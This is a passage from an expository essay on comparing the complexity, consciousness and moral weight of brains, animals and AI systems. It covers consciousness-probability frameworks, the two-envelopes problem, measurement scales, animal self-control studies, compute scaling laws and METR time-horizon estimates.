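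Chandaria and colleagues point out that this earlier work assumes computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. Their own framework also covers theories that reject this view. It sorts theories by the grain at which each one looks for consciousness:

1. outward behaviour
2. computation
3. cause and effect inside the physical system, as in integrated information theory
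4. the workings of a living organism, such as keeping itself alive
5. the organism's interaction with its surroundings

They then calculate

P(conscious) = Σ P(level i is the one that matters) × P(the system has the right organisation at level i)

To illustrate the formula, suppose an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of having the right computations but only a 1 per cent chance of being enough like a living organism. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that computation is what matters, and gives the other 10 per cent to the organism level, gets a probability of about 45 per cent. Someone with the opposite weights gets about 6 per cent, even though the two agree about the system and differ only on which grain matters.

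In the tests by Chandaria and colleagues, a human scores 1.00 and a thermostat 0.00. This is only a modest success, since any usable method would have to get those two right. Current language models score from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how someone reads the evidence and which levels they favour. Chandaria and colleagues stress that these scores show how sensitive the result is to assumptions and don't estimate how likely the models are to be conscious.

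A fly also scores highly in an illustration with invented inputs, because it has a body to keep alive and uses its senses to guide its movements. By Tomasik's figures, a person has almost a million times as many neurons as a fly, so the fly gets little weight under neuron counting. This doesn't conflict with its high score, because an animal can be very likely to be conscious and still have a tiny welfare range.

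Applying indicators to machines raises some of the same problems that Fischer and Sebo describe. Researchers developed most of the indicators by studying humans and other mammals, and nobody knows which features of their brains are essential. Chandaria and colleagues recommend treating a test that can't be applied to a system as giving no evidence either way. For example, a model without a body doesn't fail a test of whether it protects an injured limb, because the test doesn't apply to it.

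*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) also combines several theories with evidence about particular systems. It finds that the evidence counts against language models from 2024 being conscious, though not decisively, and counts much more strongly against simpler AI systems being conscious. Newer models are far more capable, and Chandaria and colleagues argue that many indicators of consciousness overlap with features that general intelligence requires. If so, making AI more capable could also make it a better candidate for consciousness. Complexity would then have some value as evidence, but only where it came with the relevant features.

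### The two-envelopes problem

Someone who can't decide between these approaches might average them, but Tomasik shows that the average can depend on the unit. Suppose we can spare either one human or two elephants from a short pain. Tomasik uses an old estimate that an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human. We give a 50 per cent chance each to the view that neuron count determines moral weight and the view that all individuals count equally.

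| | Weight by neurons | Equal weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two elephants, if one human is worth 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| One human, if two elephants are worth 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

We should help the elephants if our unit is one human's moral worth, but the human if our unit is one elephant's. This is called the two envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as another, and a similar mistake makes it seem better to switch whichever envelope you have.

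When we are uncertain only about facts, we can solve the problem by using one fixed unit. For example, suppose we have decided that activity in the brain's pleasure centres is what matters, and we know that one human has 1 unit of it. If two elephants together have an equal chance of having 0.5 or 2 units, they have 1.25 units on average, so creating two happy elephants is better than creating one happy human. If we measured in elephants instead, the size of the unit would depend on which possibility was true.

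Tomasik argues that uncertainty about values is different, because two moral views have no unit in common. Multiplying all of a view's values by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks the options, so neither view gives us a basis for deciding whether to do this. But if we do it only to the view that weighs by neurons, the human scores an average of 500.5 and the elephants 251, which reverses the result in human units.

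*The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* accepts that some kinds of averaging are wrong but argues that Rethink Priorities' method avoids the problem. One defence of using human units is that we know our own pain directly. Learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons and not 100 billion doesn't make a headache any less bad. We can therefore keep the badness of human pain fixed and treat how much a chicken feels as a question of fact. This defence works well when we are comparing theories of how brains produce pain, but less well when we are unsure whether pain or unsatisfied desires matter more, because then even the value of a human life has no fixed unit.

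Measuring moral weight in human units has a practical advantage for AI. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Kimi K2 matters a thousandth as much as a person and a 50 per cent chance that it doesn't matter at all. K2's expected weight is then 1/2,000 in human units, but a person's expected weight in units of K2 is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by K2's weight, which may be zero.

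Tomasik prefers to avoid such averages when the uncertainty is about values. He imagines a parliament in which each moral view has a faction, and the factions bargain over how to divide the available money and effort. This removes the need for a common unit, but someone still has to decide how many seats each faction gets.

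## What a defensible comparison requires

Comparisons between brains, cells and AI systems tend to go wrong in the same few ways. Anyone who makes one can avoid most of the mistakes by meeting six requirements:

1. Name the question that the number is meant to answer. A bacterium looks simpler than Microsoft Word if the question is how long its instructions are, and more complex if the question is how hard it is to make.
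2. Use the same boundary, grain and reference machine for both sides. Listing the molecules of *E. coli* but only the parameters of Kimi K2 can put the bacterium ahead, while listing the atoms of both puts the model's computer far ahead.
3. Compare a specification with a specification, or a finished system with a finished system. Kimi K2's weights take up over a thousand times as much space as the human genome, but an adult brain may store over a hundred times as much as the model.
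4. Show evidence that the measure predicts whatever people want to know. Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure for the brain's speed by 2008, and AI did not match people then.
5. Repeat the comparison with rival measures and report the whole range. Cotra's biological anchors ran from 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, and anyone who quoted just one of them would have seemed far too certain. If the question is only which system ranks higher, the intersection ordering does this job.
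6. Say in advance what result would refute the claim. When Aaronson showed that a large grid of idle logic gates has a high Φ, Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious, so it is hard to think of a calculation that would have changed his mind.

The evidence requirement is the hardest to meet. Psychologists have worked on it the longest, because they try to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety.

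### Construct validity and ratios

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is named after. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who developed the idea in 1955, argued that no single result could establish construct validity. Researchers need a theory of how the concept relates to things they can observe, and they have to check whether the test's scores fit that theory. A valid measure of complexity should agree with other measures of the same concept and should not simply measure size indirectly.

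The perturbational complexity index does well by this standard, because researchers checked it against people whose state of consciousness they knew. That check supports using the index on human patients, but not to rank species.

Even a valid measure supports only some kinds of statement. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales in 1946 by how much we can change the numbers without changing what they mean. If m is a measured value, then

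ranking scale: m can become f(m), for any function f that always increases

ratio scale: m can become a × m, for any positive number a

Weight is measured on a ratio scale. Ten kilograms is twice five kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds. A ranking scale gives only the order, so "twice as much" has no meaning on it.

One can defend the claim that a brain stores several hundred times as many bits as Kimi K2, but not the claim that it is several hundred times as complex, because the ratio depends on how complexity is measured. For example, a 6-bit memory holds twice as many bits as a 3-bit memory but has eight times as many possible states (64 rather than 8). Bits and states are both on ratio scales, and the 6-bit memory ranks higher on both, but nothing in the idea of complexity determines which ratio to use. Formulas for moral weight have the same weakness, since changing the exponent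 on neuron count keeps the order of the species but changes every ratio.

### Brain size and self-control in animals

The best-known test of whether brain size predicts ability across many species is a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues. They gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, according to *The comparative science of “self-control”*.

In one task, an animal learns to take food out of an opaque cylinder through its open end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent cylinder, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. In the other, called the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then watches someone move it to another, and fails if it goes back to the first place. Of the factors examined, absolute brain volume best predicted a species' score, and social group size predicted it poorly.

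*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* points out that, after accounting for shared ancestry, the study found a significant correlation only among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01). For the other mammals p was 0.71, which means that a correlation at least as strong as the one observed would appear 71% of the time even if there were no true correlation.

Birds are a bigger problem for brain volume as a measure. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to three members of the crow family. Ravens passed every trial, jackdaws 97 per cent and New Caledonian crows 92 per cent, about as well as great apes. Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains* that absolute brain size still predicted scores among birds, even though birds did as well as primates with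 much larger brains. In *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, great tits, whose brains weigh about a four-hundredth as much as a chimpanzee's, passed 80 per cent of the time.

Neuron counts partly explain the self-control scores. Birds pack their neurons densely, and a raven has about 1.2 billion in the part of its brain that corresponds to our cortex, as many as some monkeys have in their cortex. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in 2017 that the number of neurons in this region correlates better with the scores than brain volume does. Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022) found that among 111 bird species, those with more neurons there were more likely to invent new ways of feeding.

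A chimpanzee has several times as many cortical neurons as a raven but does no better on the cylinder task. The task may be too easy to separate them, since neither can score above 100 per cent. Counting only cortical neurons puts people, with 16 billion, above elephants, with under 6 billion, which seems right, but by one estimate pilot whales have 37 billion, which would put them above people.

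Researchers don't agree on which measure of size to use. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a study of 39 carnivore species in which brain size relative to body size predicted success at solving a problem, but calls the whole hypothesis "highly controversial". There is also a question of construct validity, because Kabadayi and colleagues define self-control as turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, while the cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a movement, and a species could be good at one and bad at the other.

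### Training compute and performance in AI

Training compute is a better predictor, at least among models that one company builds in the same way at different sizes. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, falls along a smooth curve:

loss = L<sub>0</sub> + a × C<sup>−b</sup>

Here C is the training compute, L<sub>0</sub> is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b come from fitting the curve to small models. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often it would solve a set of programming problems.

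Compute predicts ability less well across families of models than within one. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored about seven percentage points higher on a broad set of exam questions. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared dozens of public models and found that ability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute within each family, but that families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.

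A comparison of training compute also has to account for when each model was trained. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a new model needs about a twenty-seventh of the compute that an equally capable model needed three years earlier. The 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP used to train Kimi K2 would have produced a much weaker model in 2022.

Even loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, can fail to track ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures for text prediction have departed from their earlier trend, while two broader measures of capability have not. One of these, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, suggest that the gap arises because models differ in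 how much they gain from writing longer answers. This is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible because an agent has to use what it has written as well as predict given text, and loss measures only the prediction.

### Why the two trends can't be joined

We can't yet plot animals on one line and AI models on another and read off which animal a given model has reached. That would require three things we currently lack: a test that both have taken, a way of converting brain size into compute, and some evidence that the same increase produces the same improvement on both lines.

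A trend between size and ability fitted to monkeys and apes does not carry over to other mammals, and it would badly underestimate a great tit's abilities. Similarly, a trend fitted to one family of AI models gives the wrong answer for another family trained with the same compute. Great tits and chimpanzees share a distant ancestor, neurons and a need to find food, yet the relationship between size and ability differs between them. The differences between animals and machines are much larger, so we have no grounds for assuming that the relationship is the same for both.

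### Giving people and AI the same tasks

For forecasts, there is a way around complexity altogether, which is to give people and AI systems the same work and compare the results. The best-known example is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which we can write as

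probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With b = 1, an agent with a horizon of four hours would complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are. It isn't the time that the agent works, which is usually much shorter.

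In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of about 54 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version of our reference model. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than twice the longest horizon METR had measured when Cotra made her forecasts for the year weeks earlier. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

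The trend is more reliable than any single value. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) also found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent. *How to game the METR plot* gives an odd example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four, and the curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes.

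*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that including them would raise METR's time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But none of the variations in that analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent.

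Measuring tasks in hours gives a ratio scale for their length but not for their difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model with twice the horizon of another can do tasks that take people twice as long, but we shouldn't call it twice as capable.

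A more serious concern is that the results may not apply to ordinary work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well AI agents perform on research inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026) reports that the agents finish 46 per cent of real tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of a few hours, less than a tenth of a working week.

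*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80 per cent success, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. I would not take those ratios literally.

Naam reaches METR's scale through the Epoch index, which adds error. METR's human times also come from people who are new to the task. An employee who knows the project would finish sooner, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. Messy work is also probably harder for AI than METR's original tasks suggest.

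A time horizon also depends on what counts as part of the system, so anyone who quotes one should say whether the model could use written reasoning and tools. GPT-6 Astra normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it without written reasoning and got a horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour. We can't compare that figure directly with a working week, because the tasks were different.

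Judgment about research is harder to test, because a computer can't check the answers. TASTE, a benchmark from the AI company Anthropic, tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs. Human researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model in the original tests scored 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Models also did poorly on METR's new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work, though. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was "clearly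 below the bar".

Performance on shared tasks also can't settle questions about moral status. A model may feel nothing even if it can complete a week's worth of programming, and newborn babies matter morally even though they can't complete any of METR's tasks.

### Auditing "this model is as complex as a mouse brain"

A claim that Kimi K2 is as complex as a mouse brain probably comes from comparing parameters with synapses. A mouse brain has about 71 million neurons, and if each has 7,000 synapses, as in people, the total is about 5×10<sup>11</sup> synapses. Kimi K2 has 1.04×10<sup>12</sup> parameters, so the two counts differ by only about a factor of two.

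The sentence could be about how much the two systems can store, what they can do, or how much they matter morally, and a reader is likely to assume one of the last two.

The comparison between Kimi K2 and a mouse brain also uses a different boundary and grain for each. The count for Kimi K2 includes everything that determines what it computes, apart from a short program, but a list of the brain's synapse strengths leaves out which neurons each synapse joins. Identifying one of the brain's 71 million neurons takes 26 bits, while recording a synapse's strength takes 4.7. Recording both for every synapse could take up to 1.9 terabytes, more than six times as much as the strengths alone. There is also no agreed reference machine, because nobody has a program that could turn such a list into a working mouse brain.

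The claim does compare two finished systems, so it passes that requirement. It does worse when we try rival measures:

| Measure | Mouse brain | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 relative to the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: genome against training code | 5.4×10<sup>9</sup> bits | about 8×10<sup>7</sup> bits | 0.015 |
| Synapses against parameters active for one token | 5×10<sup>11</sup> | 3.3×10<sup>10</sup> | 0.07 |
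| Neurons against artificial neurons | 71 million | 47 million | 0.7 |
| Synapses against all parameters | 5×10<sup>11</sup> | 1.04×10<sup>12</sup> | 2 |
| Storage: synapse strengths against weights | 0.3 terabytes | 0.5 to 2 terabytes | 1.6 to 7 |

The answers range from about a seventieth of a mouse brain to seven mouse brains. Adding the training text to the model's specification would multiply the top of that range by more than ten thousand, unless we also added everything the mouse had seen and smelled to the mouse's.

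There is also no evidence that any of these numbers predicts ability. Kimi K2 can write a computer program, while a mouse can find food, avoid owls and raise its young. To compare them, we would need tasks that both can attempt. The Animal-AI Testbed, a simulated arena where AI agents face puzzles borrowed from animal research, shows how this might work. A model could control a simulated body there and try mazes and memory tests like those given to laboratory mice.

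That would also make the claim testable. Someone making the claim could predict that Kimi K2 will score within ten percentage points of mice on a set of tests chosen in advance, and withdraw the claim if it doesn't. Without such a prediction, the numbers show at most that Kimi K2 has roughly twice as many parameters as a mouse brain has synapses, and the number of synapses is very uncertain.
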